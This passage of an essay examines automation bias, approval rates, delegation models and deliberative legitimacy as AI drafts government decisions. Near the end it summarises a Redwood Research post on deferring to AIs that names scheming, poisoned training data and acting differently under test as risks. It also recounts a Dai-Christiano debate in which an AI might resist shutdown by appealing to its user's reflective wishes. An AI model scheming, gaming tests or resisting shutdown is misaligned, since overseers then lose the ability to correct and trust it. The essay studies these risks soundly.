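Doctors have shown a similar weakness on tasks closer to professional work than puzzles are. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with diagnostic advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors given error-free advice. Every doctor received AI advice, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better with none.

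People also seem to catch fewer errors when rejecting a suggestion takes more effort. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. Officials in a ministry have much the same incentive, because approving a draft usually takes one click, while rejecting it often means writing a memo to explain why. In the same study, people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

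The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses automation bias among the risks to human autonomy and describes the evidence as early. That seems fair, since most experiments last an hour or less. Over several months, an official might learn which of the software's mistakes to look for, or might stop looking.

### Too much doubt

People can also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster, with money at stake. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than the model's. In other experiments, people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's, so neither attitude seems to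 be fixed.

Soldiers might follow a machine's advice more readily than civilians, since they train to act quickly on a system's output. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger, from nine countries, who had attended university. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds, and judged whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

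In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated the chance of following it at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after allowing for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of AI. The cadets therefore seem less prone to errors of commission. The test couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only when they received advice.

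Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice 44.4 per cent of the time and the public 45.1 per cent, and they conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. These rejection rates are probably much too high. Each of the 702 members of the public had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so one would expect 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The public's percentages come from 1,592 rounds, which is close to that total, so they seem to include rounds in which people's first answer was already right and the AI agreed with it. These people had no reason to switch, but would be counted as having rejected the advice.

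The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often for those described as tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, but the descriptions were uninformative, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description. The cadets couldn't have known that, and a minister who is told that her software has passed extensive tests usually can't check the claim either.

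People can become less careful about checking a tool's work even when test results correctly show that the tool is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. If 97 per cent of plans are viable, as with the best tool in the DASH experiments, a checker might see one bad plan in 33, and would probably be less alert to it than someone who sees one in three.

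People can die when operators wrongly accept a machine's output or wrongly reject it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Navy's use of the Aegis combat system with the Army's use of the Patriot air defence system. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misidentified as missiles, killing three airmen. The usual advice after the Patriot deaths would be to question the machine more, but the Vincennes crew did question it and rejected a correct identification.

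Officials may treat an algorithm much as they treat a human adviser. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

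The second experiment, with 904 participants, did find what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. People followed a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whatever its source. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no such pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more careful. That is plausible, but the effect in the second experiment may also have been fragile.

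These results are often taken as evidence against automation bias, but they only compare how often people follow an algorithm and an expert. People who follow both equally often may be checking both carefully or neither. The West Point cadets also switched answers about equally often for an AI (6.5 per cent) and a human (6.1 per cent). So if a ministry replaces its analysts with software, its officials may defer no more readily than before, but they may do so on many more drafts.

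### Does the pair beat its better half?

A person who accepted all of a machine's good work and corrected all of its mistakes would do better than the person or the machine alone. To see how close people come to this, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared a person, an AI and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

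Whether a person and an AI together did better than the better of the two alone depended a great deal on which one that was. In one experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across their data, with gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

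An official who is less accurate than an AI can make the pair less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the AI is right on 90 per cent of cases and the official on 70 per cent, and she replaces its answer with her own judgement on a fifth of cases. If her choice of cases is unrelated to their difficulty or to the AI's errors, the pair is right on 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 per cent. She improves on the AI only if she is more likely than it to be right on the cases she picks.

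Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the pairs did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions. This finding is much less certain than the others because only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. It suggests that people may gain more from drafting options with an AI than from judging options the AI has already drafted.

The experiments date from between 2020 and 2023 and used AI systems that are now very outdated. Newer systems are better at many tasks, so the bird case has probably become rarer and the hotel case more common. Later trials with doctors have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only their usual resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due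 to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, although the researchers had written its instructions carefully and the doctors who used it wrote their own.

A follow-up trial with 92 doctors, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about patient care, which may have several reasonable answers. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as doctors using it.

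These findings concern accuracy, which is only one reason to have a person approve something. A parliament's vote, for example, gives a law its authority even if a computer could have predicted the vote. But for institutions that keep people in the process to catch mistakes, it matters that people also introduced mistakes in many of these experiments.

### What an approval rate can reveal

Outside the laboratory, nobody usually knows which proposals were bad, so people tend to judge human oversight by how often the human approves a proposal. Suppose 1,000 proposals reach a minister, 50 of them bad. If she catches 30 per cent of the bad ones and approves everything else, she rejects 15 and approves 98.5 per cent. If she catches 90 per cent, she rejects 45 and approves 95.5 per cent. Her approval rate differs by only three points, but 35 bad proposals get through in the first case and five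 in the second.

The comparison gets worse when she also rejects some good proposals. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, c the share of bad ones she catches and f the share of good ones she wrongly rejects. Then

approval rate = 1 − b × c − (1 − b) × f

| Reviewer | Bad proposals caught | Good proposals rejected | Approval rate | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 15 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 98.5 per cent | 35 |
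| Careful | 45 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95.5 per cent | 5 |
| Careless and contrary | 15 of 50 | 30 of 950 | 95.5 per cent | 35 |

The careful reviewer and the contrary one have the same approval rate, though one lets through seven times as many bad proposals.

An approval rate limits the share of bad proposals a reviewer can have caught, if there is an independent estimate of how many were bad. She can't have caught more bad proposals than she rejected, so the share she caught is at most the rejection rate divided by the proportion of proposals that were bad. If a minister rejects 1 per cent of proposals and an audit finds that 10 per cent were bad, she caught at most a tenth of the bad ones.

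### Approval in the field

In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer scored each person's answers to a questionnaire and assigned a profile, which a caseworker could change. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that caseworkers changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases.

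People often cite this figure as proof of rubber-stamping, but whether it is depends on how often the computer was wrong. If it put one person in ten in the wrong profile, caseworkers corrected at most 5.8 per cent of its mistakes. If it was wrong about one person in 200, they could have corrected all of them. A short questionnaire was probably not that accurate, so the figure suggests that caseworkers seldom questioned the result. But a caseworker who disagreed could also change the answers she typed in until the computer produced the profile she wanted, and that would not count as a change. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal had objected to their legal basis.

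Caseworkers may agree with a computer for reasons other than trust. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, mentions that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A caseworker who overrules the computer has to defend her decision if it turns out badly, but she can blame the computer if she agrees with it. He also quotes an earlier study by Wagner and colleagues, which found that people may rubber-stamp a computer's proposal because they lack the "time, context or skills" to judge the individual case.

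In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire with her, and the system assigns a risk level, from negligible to extreme, that affects how much protection she gets. The *New York Times* reported in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024) that officers accepted the system's score about 95 per cent of the time, although their training allows them to overrule it. A judicial review of 98 women who were killed after the system had assessed them found that it had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk.

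Those 55 deaths don't show that the scores were bad or that officers should have changed more of them. Suppose 9,000 women have a low score and a one in 1,000 chance of being killed, while 1,000 have a high score and an eight in 1,000 chance. One would expect nine deaths in the first group and eight in the second. More than half of the women killed would have had a low score, even though a high score meant eight times the risk. To judge the officers, one would need to know what happened to women whose scores they raised and to similar women whose scores they left alone.

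The most disputed case is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said the army had checked people marked by the system for about 20 seconds before approving them as targets, mostly to confirm that they were men. The officers said the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. The military denied this account and said that analysts had to verify each target independently.

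In a footnote to the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues judge that the early reports of approval within seconds were probably incorrect, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, the main decision was the commanders' choice of an error rate, made before any analyst looked at a target. If Abraham's sources are right, the check could have caught only one kind of mistake, because confirming that someone is a man doesn't establish that he belongs to an armed group. Nobody outside the military has published data that would show which account is right.

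The length of a review is weak evidence by itself of whether the reviewer catches errors. Officials spent about 20 seconds on each answer that Consult had sorted, which could be enough when the whole answer is on the screen and a mistake does little harm. The same time is much too short for checking evidence spread across several intelligence files when a mistake would kill a family.

Software developers probably give more approvals than any other group. A coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs, usually has to ask permission before it changes a file or runs a command. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so even attentive users would approve most of them. But someone who has approved forty requests in an hour may not read the next one, which might delete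 a folder.

Many developers stop approving requests one at a time as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, or from level 5 to about level 7 on the undersea ladder. Users may interrupt because they have caught a mistake or only because they have changed their mind, so it isn't clear that experienced users catch more mistakes than those who still approve each step.

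## When is it reasonable to approve a proposal without working through it?

It can be reasonable to approve a proposal without working through it. A minister who receives 1,000 proposals a year and spends two hours on each needs 2,000 hours, which is more than a working year. If her software is right more often than she is, her corrections may also do harm, as people's corrections seem to have done in many experiments that paired them with AI. She could reasonably sign most proposals immediately and save her time for the few where her own judgement adds something.

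### The busy superior

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out this argument for firms. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, overruling him will probably make things worse, so she "optimally rubber-stamps" his proposal.

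In their model, the two choose among several projects that look alike until someone studies them, and a blind pick is worse than doing nothing. The best project for her is worth B. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests match. She finds out which project is best with probability E, and he does with probability e. If she knows, she picks her own favourite. If only he knows, she accepts his. Before subtracting the cost of her own study, she can expect

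E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose the best response to the faulty heater is worth £10 million to the minister. The software finds the option that best meets its own criteria 90 per cent of the time, and that option is worth 80 per cent as much to her as the best response. If she approves the proposal without studying it, she can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × £10 million = £7.2 million. Study can add at most the remaining £2.8 million, so raising her chance of knowing the best response by ten percentage points is worth £280,000. With better software (99 per cent and 95 per cent), the same study is worth only about £60,000.

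Urgency strengthens the case for approving a proposal without working through it. Suppose the proposal on a decision-maker's desk would achieve 80 per cent of the possible benefit, and each day of study gives her a 5 per cent chance of finding the best response, which would achieve all of it. A day of study then gains an expected 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 of a day's full benefit for each remaining day, but loses 0.8 of a day's benefit because nothing happens while she reads. Study is worthwhile only if more than 80 days remain. If the benefit will end in 60 days because people will stop using heaters anyway, she should sign now. If it will end in 100 days, she should study for up to 20 days and then sign the best proposal she has. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose aims differ from hers may gain by submitting his proposal late, when she has less reason to study it.

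The result depends on the assumption that the proposer's favourite project never leaves the approver worse off than doing nothing. A footnote covers the case without that assumption. If one of the plausible projects would hurt the approver, and the proposer can prove that his proposal isn't that one, she should refuse to sign until he does. A minister can apply this without working through the whole proposal, by asking for evidence that rules out the worst outcome.

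Checking also has a drawback in Aghion and Tirole's model that may not carry over to AI. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to study the projects. They conclude that a firm should give its managers more people than they can comfortably supervise, which limits how much the managers can interfere, because nobody would believe a mere promise not to. Overruling AI software presumably doesn't make its work less thorough, so a minister can check that work without this side effect.

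### Promising not to amend

A legislature can even give up its right to change a proposal. The US House of Representatives sometimes votes under a "closed rule", which lets members accept or reject a committee's bill but not amend it. This gives power to whoever writes the proposal, as in the school budget vote, and a majority of the House could refuse the rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, explain why a majority might agree to it.

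In their model, nobody knows at first exactly what a policy will do. A committee can put work into finding out, but it wants something different from what the full chamber wants. For example, an agriculture committee that wants high farm incomes might learn how much farmers will earn without a subsidy and then propose one. The chamber knows that the committee has a reason to make farmers look poor, so it can't take a large proposal at face value. If the chamber can amend the bill, the committee gets little influence in return for its research and may not do any. Under a closed rule, which bars amendments, the committee gets more of what it wants, so it has more reason to do the research, and the chamber can often infer more from the bill.

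Their formulas make it possible to compare the two rules. Suppose a policy's effect is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range one unit wide, and measure the chamber's loss by the square of the distance between the outcome and what it wanted. The table sets its average loss at 100 when nobody has done any research:

| Distance between what the committee and the chamber want | Committee does research, chamber can amend | Committee does research, chamber cannot amend |
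|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 73 | 99 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 175 |

When the chamber's and the committee's preferred policies are 0.1 apart, the chamber does best under a closed rule, which bars amendments. At 0.2, it should keep the right to amend if the committee will do the research anyway. If the committee would do the research only under a closed rule, the closed rule is slightly better. At 0.25, the chamber does better keeping the right to amend, even if it then has to vote without the research.

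The argument also assumes that the chamber keeps its promise to restrict amendments. Once the bill has shown members what the committee knows, they will want to amend it, and a committee that expects this has less reason to do the research. Gilligan and Krehbiel think precedents, standing rules and leaders with reputations to protect make the assumption roughly true in the House. Their best modern example is energy policy in the 1970s. After several sessions without a national energy law, the House set up a special committee with extra staff and more moderate members, restricted amendments to its bill, and passed the bill. Since the House made all these changes together, the restriction on amendments may have contributed little.

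AI weakens the case for a closed rule, because software can analyze the evidence whether or not its advice will have influence, so a chamber can get the research and still amend the bill. The case is stronger when the research depends on people who could withdraw their support, such as an agency that might stop paying for laboratory tests if ministers kept ignoring the results.

### When a check is worth its cost

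These models explain why quick approval can make sense in general, but a minister needs to know whether to check the proposal in front of her. Let p be the chance that it has a serious flaw, d the chance that a check would find the flaw, L the loss if nobody finds it, and c the cost of the check, including delay. If she signs without checking, she expects to lose p × L. If she checks first, she expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L, and she pays c. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

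p × d × L > c

Suppose a proposal to take a heater off sale has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw, a check would find the flaw half the time, and missing it would cost £10 million. The check is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.5 × £10 million = £100,000. If injuries from the heater cost £25,000 for each day it stays on sale, a four-day check costs that much before counting staff time.

The same rule strongly supports short checks. Comparing the serial number in the order with the hospital reports might take an hour, which costs about £1,000 in delay. The check pays for itself even if there is only a one in 5,000 chance that the order has a flaw, provided the check would catch it half the time. A minister who skipped this check and recalled the wrong heater could not use the rule to justify the mistake.

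A check can also reject good proposals. If it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them and each would have been worth £2 million, the value of each check falls by about £20,000. The rule covers only mistakes, and people may have other reasons to examine a proposal, such as making the decision legitimate.

### Why the numbers are hard to know

A new AI system has no long record from which to estimate p, the share of its proposals that have flaws, and clean checks are weaker evidence than they seem. If 2 per cent of proposals have flaws and checks find half of those, only 1 per cent of checks will find anything, and 300 checks in a row will come out clean about 5 per cent of the time. A ministry therefore needs about 300 clean checks to be fairly confident that p is below 2 per cent, and the supplier may well replace the model before then.

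Estimating d requires knowing about flaws the checkers missed. The experiments on catching a machine's errors found very different rates depending on the task, the incentives and the time available, so a rate measured on puzzles is a poor guide to the rate for plug standards. d also depends on the checker's skill. If the software gets better at avoiding obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to find, so d can fall while p improves.

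Using an average for L can be badly misleading. Suppose 90 per cent of flaws cost £1 million and 10 per cent cost £91 million, so the average is £10 million. The check finds 55 per cent of the cheap flaws but only 5 per cent of the expensive ones, so it finds half of all flaws. These are the same averages as before, but the check is now worth

0.02 × (0.9 × 0.55 × £1 million + 0.1 × 0.05 × £91 million) = £19,000

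instead of £100,000. A check that mostly finds typing errors and wrong dates could easily look like this.

The cost c seems the easiest to estimate, since staff time and delay both have a price. But the person estimating the cost of delay often wants to move quickly, and may overestimate it. A check can also be worth more than the rule implies, because it helps the ministry estimate p. If one software error affects fifty draft orders, finding it in the first can allow the ministry to correct the other forty-nine.

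### Hiring someone who wants something else

Aghion and Tirole assume that the superior knows how well her subordinate's interests match hers. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider this unrealistic for AI. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, they ask when someone should hand decisions to an agent while unsure about its accuracy, values and "reach", meaning the problems and options open to it.

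One analysis of delegation finds that being willing to hand over every kind of decision is extremely demanding. Under its assumptions, a person who is willing to do this must expect that she would come to share the agent's preferences if she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. A ministry is unlikely to be in that position with any adviser, human or AI. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less, because the agent's better information can make up for different aims.

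One of the paper's examples comes close to the dividing line. Alice can open a box that pays −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, or leave it shut. On her own she opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he chooses for her. But when the box is open, his own payoff is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, so he is either too keen or too reluctant to open it. With Bob choosing, Alice earns about 1.92. She would earn 2.33 if Bob wanted exactly what she wanted, so his information is useful, but his different aims slightly more than cancel out the benefit.

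Another example is meant to show that delegation can be worthwhile despite such differences. The box now holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice leaves it shut. Bob can again rule out a wrong value, but he cares about the square root of each sum, so losing $400 counts as 20 and winning $225 as 15. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire him for $50, but his choices earn her only about $23 per box before the fee. Their score counts an avoided loss as a gain and subtracts the fee from whatever the box holds, so the fee makes refusing a bad box look like a bigger success. At a fee of $10, Alice would do better with Bob than without him, though a Bob who shared her attitude to money would earn her about $29 per box before the fee. Their general claim therefore holds, but not at the $50 fee in this example.

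The options open to an agent can matter as much as its accuracy or values. An agent with access to better opportunities may be worth hiring even if its judgement is ordinary. But an AI may also have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or may enter negotiations with much higher stakes than a person would have faced. Even an accurate AI could then leave the person who hired it worse off.

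Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides reason with perfect consistency, and concede that this rarely holds for AI systems built from neural networks. They also suggest learning from experience when to delegate, but warn that this works less well as the stakes rise. A ministry can learn from a thousand routine letters whether it still needs to read them, but it might only ever need one plan for stopping a run on the banks, so it can't learn in the same way whether to trust that plan.

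### Work that nobody can check

Sometimes a check has almost no chance of catching a bad proposal (d is close to zero) because the people in charge can't tell good work from bad. The rule then rarely justifies a check, even when the possible loss is large, but they can still reject the proposal. A 2 per cent chance of losing £10 million is an expected loss of £200,000, so a minister who can't check such a proposal should reject it unless it would be worth at least about £204,000 if sound.

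In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers letting AIs do virtually all the work of building safer successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Redwood expects people to defer on more and more decisions as AI improves, because keeping humans involved will become too slow. It thinks full deference is probably the best strategy left if developers are in a great hurry, but says this would carry huge risks and that buying more time would be much better.

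Since people could check little after the handover, Redwood's plan puts the effort into reducing p beforehand. Developers would test how the AI behaves on tasks they can judge, improve it, and try to establish that its good behaviour carries over to tasks they can't judge. These tests could mislead them for several reasons:

- The AI might be scheming, which means hiding aims of its own in order to gain power.
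- Someone might have tampered with its training data.
- The AI might behave differently because it can tell that it is in a test.

The post mostly assumes that developers have solved these problems, though it acknowledges that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. Anyone who uses the post to justify deference therefore has to show separately that the AI isn't scheming.

Redwood Research also recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because they are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. It argues from Amdahl's law that using a smarter AI would save little time. Such an AI might work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, but people would still need at least a few months to make the handover safe.

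The hope is that an AI that starts out good enough will make its successors better still. The post tentatively estimates the chance of success after a good start at more than 90 per cent, with perhaps a month's lead over rivals. But according to the post, nobody really knows how good the start has to be, so developers might be unable to tell whether the estimate applies to them. The post suggests that people could begin by deferring to AI on some kinds of work and continue to do the rest themselves.

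### Leaving the means to the machine

Even under full deference to AI, Redwood Research wants people to keep the long-run choices about values, such as how the Earth should be governed. A ministry could apply this on a smaller scale, with the minister choosing the goals and AI working out how to reach them. She could then approve the means quickly without giving up anything she cares about, if the goals and means can be separated.

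The exchange between Wei Dai and Paul Christiano about strategy-stealing centered on the closely related problem of whether an AI can respect its user's current wishes and still succeed in the long run. Dai compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see her opponent getting better positions, but she can't stop this unless she lets her own AI choose every move, aiming only to win and ignoring her ideas about how to win.

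Dai objected that Christiano's broad instructions didn't match his earlier writing, which described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that an AI would be safe, and much more broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only steps in training. The AI that people eventually used would learn from a smarter one that knew which resources mattered, and it would do what its user would want on reflection. If the user would think that her rivals were gathering more useful resources, the AI would gather those too.

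Dai then asked what would happen if the user tried to turn the AI off. The AI might resist if it believed she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that ideas like "shut down" and "in control" also had to be understood as she would understand them on reflection. He added that it might be safer to make an AI accept correction in every case, even where people wouldn't want that on reflection. They hadn't settled the matter when Christiano said he was short of time.

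Dai's worry seems right for anyone who approves plans without reading them. An AI that follows a minister's current wishes will repeat her mistakes. If it follows what she would want on reflection, it has to work out what she values, which was supposed to be her job. The two plans might look the same to her. Dai's chess example is also easier than policy in one important way, because everyone agrees on what winning at chess means.

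Suppose the minister asks for fewer burns at a reasonable cost and leaves the rest to her software. One plug standard, A, costs £2 million a year and prevents 90 burns. Another, B, costs £5 million and prevents 100. B prevents ten more burns at £300,000 each, so the choice depends on how much she would pay to prevent one. If she says £200,000, the software will choose A. But the ten extra burns under A might mostly happen in care homes, or B might make the cheapest heaters so expensive that poor families go cold. Her figure doesn't cover either possibility, and she couldn't have listed every such case in advance. She may find out that she cares about some of them only when she sees them in a plan.

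Software can do part of the sorting by ranking the standards again with different values. If nobody in the ministry would pay more than £300,000 to prevent a burn, A ranks first at any figure they choose, and the minister can sign quickly. If some would pay £200,000 and others £400,000, the minister should choose between those values herself. This works only for the values that someone has thought to vary, and it wouldn't have revealed the burns in care homes unless someone had asked who would get hurt.

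## What is lost when deliberation shrinks to approval?

Many political theorists think deliberation does more than find the right answer. Suppose software proposes the same recall a minister would have chosen after a month of study, and she signs it that day. These theorists would say she lost something by skipping the deliberation, even though she reached the same decision a month sooner.

Ministers have always signed papers they hadn't worked through, but the officials who prepared those papers argued over them first. An engineer wanted a new plug standard, a lawyer doubted it would survive a legal challenge, and the product recall the minister signed came out of their dispute. If software prepares the same recall, the minister still signs it, but the engineer and lawyer never have that dispute. Faster preparation can therefore remove much of an institution's deliberation while leaving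 authorisation unchanged.

### Finding out what to want

In *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987), the French political theorist Bernard Manin objected to theories that treat people's wishes as settled before politics begins. He argued that the source of legitimacy is "not the predetermined will of individuals, but rather the process of its formation". People come to a discussion with vague or conflicting wishes, and they learn what they want partly by hearing other people's reasons.

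Deliberation seems to have changed what electricity customers in Texas wanted. In the late 1990s, eight utilities each invited a random sample of customers to spend a weekend discussing future power supplies and questioning experts. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four fifths. Customers could say this without having to pay, and some may have wanted to please the organisers. But if an aligned AI had surveyed them on Friday and planned accordingly, it would have served wishes that many no longer held on Sunday. It might have predicted the change, but then it would have had to choose which answers to follow.

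Discussion also brings out knowledge that nobody has written down. A nurse in a care home might know that the night staff tape over a heater's safety switch because the heater keeps cutting out. If no incident report mentions the tape, software that reads only the reports will miss it. The software could send questions to every care home in the country, which would reach more nurses than any meeting, but then the ministry would be consulting people again and waiting for their answers.

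Lawmakers' experience so far is mixed. Katie McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Ryan Calo, a law professor, worries that language models will encourage conformity, because they learn from existing laws and lawmakers may want to depart from those. McQue also describes how Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's legislature, used a language model to compare how states protect the data they hold. It pointed her to an existing type of law, she contacted a digital rights group about it, and she then introduced a bill based on California's. The software led her to consult people who knew the subject, although Calo could object that her bill still followed another state's law.

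### Reasons or results?

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson write in *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004) that deliberative democracy affirms "the need to justify decisions made by citizens and their representatives". Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) sets a stricter test, under which an outcome is legitimate only if it could be "the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals". Cohen also wanted real institutions to mirror the ideal discussion as far as possible. A ministry that only signs proposals doesn't do this, although the words "could be" seem to leave room for AI, which might be good at working out what equals would agree on.

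Other philosophers judge institutions by their results. Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that people have no basic right to a share of political power, and that the best form of government is whichever produces the best results over time. On this view, the missing argument is no loss if software-drafted recalls prevent more burns. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf holds a milder position. He distinguishes "input" legitimacy, which comes from people taking part, from "output" legitimacy, which a government earns by solving their problems.

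David Estlund grants in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others what to do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He imagines the reply to such an expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The minister can answer that parliament gave her the power to order recalls. She would find it harder to tell a bankrupt heater importer why she had decided against him, because she would have to look up the reasons.

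The case for judging by results is strong when people agree on what a good result is, as nearly everyone does about burns, but much weaker when they disagree. Someone has to decide how many burns must be prevented to justify making the cheapest heaters unaffordable, and until then nobody can say whether the software's results are better.

### Reasons that a court will accept

American courts can enforce the duty to give reasons. They can set aside a federal rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency's explanation is inadequate, even if the agency had the power to issue the rule. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned the Transportation Department, which now plans to draft rules with Gemini. In 1981 its road safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, mainly because carmakers planned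 to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone and had given no reason for not doing so.

*Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) argues from this standard against the Gemini plan. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, points out that language models make the kinds of factual and logical mistakes that courts look for. He also argues that even a faultless draft could fall short. An agency must consider public comments, keep an open mind on important questions and fully defend any model it relies on, and he doubts that officials who merely proofread a machine's work have done this. He quotes an earlier ruling that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". He calls the arguments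 against rubber-stamping reasonable but untested.

Ascher thinks that relying too heavily on AI could defeat an agency's own purposes, because courts would throw out its rules. Whether AI would still save time depends on how often that happens. Suppose AI cuts the time a rule takes from 48 months to 38, and a careful human draft would never lose in court. If the agency lost with the AI draft, it would spend 18 months on the case and 38 more on a new rule. The AI draft is still quicker on average if its chance of losing is below 10/56, or about 18 per cent. An agency that cares only about speed might reasonably take that risk, though people who rely on the rule in the meantime may disagree.

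A court can read an agency's explanation, but it can seldom find out whether anyone at the agency thought about it. In 1936 the Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Secretary of Agriculture fixing the fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. It said that "the one who decides must hear", though subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence first. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not question the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. Ascher urges advocates to press the Transportation Department to disclose whether it has used AI on a rule, which would make the issue easier to raise.

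### The humanities grants

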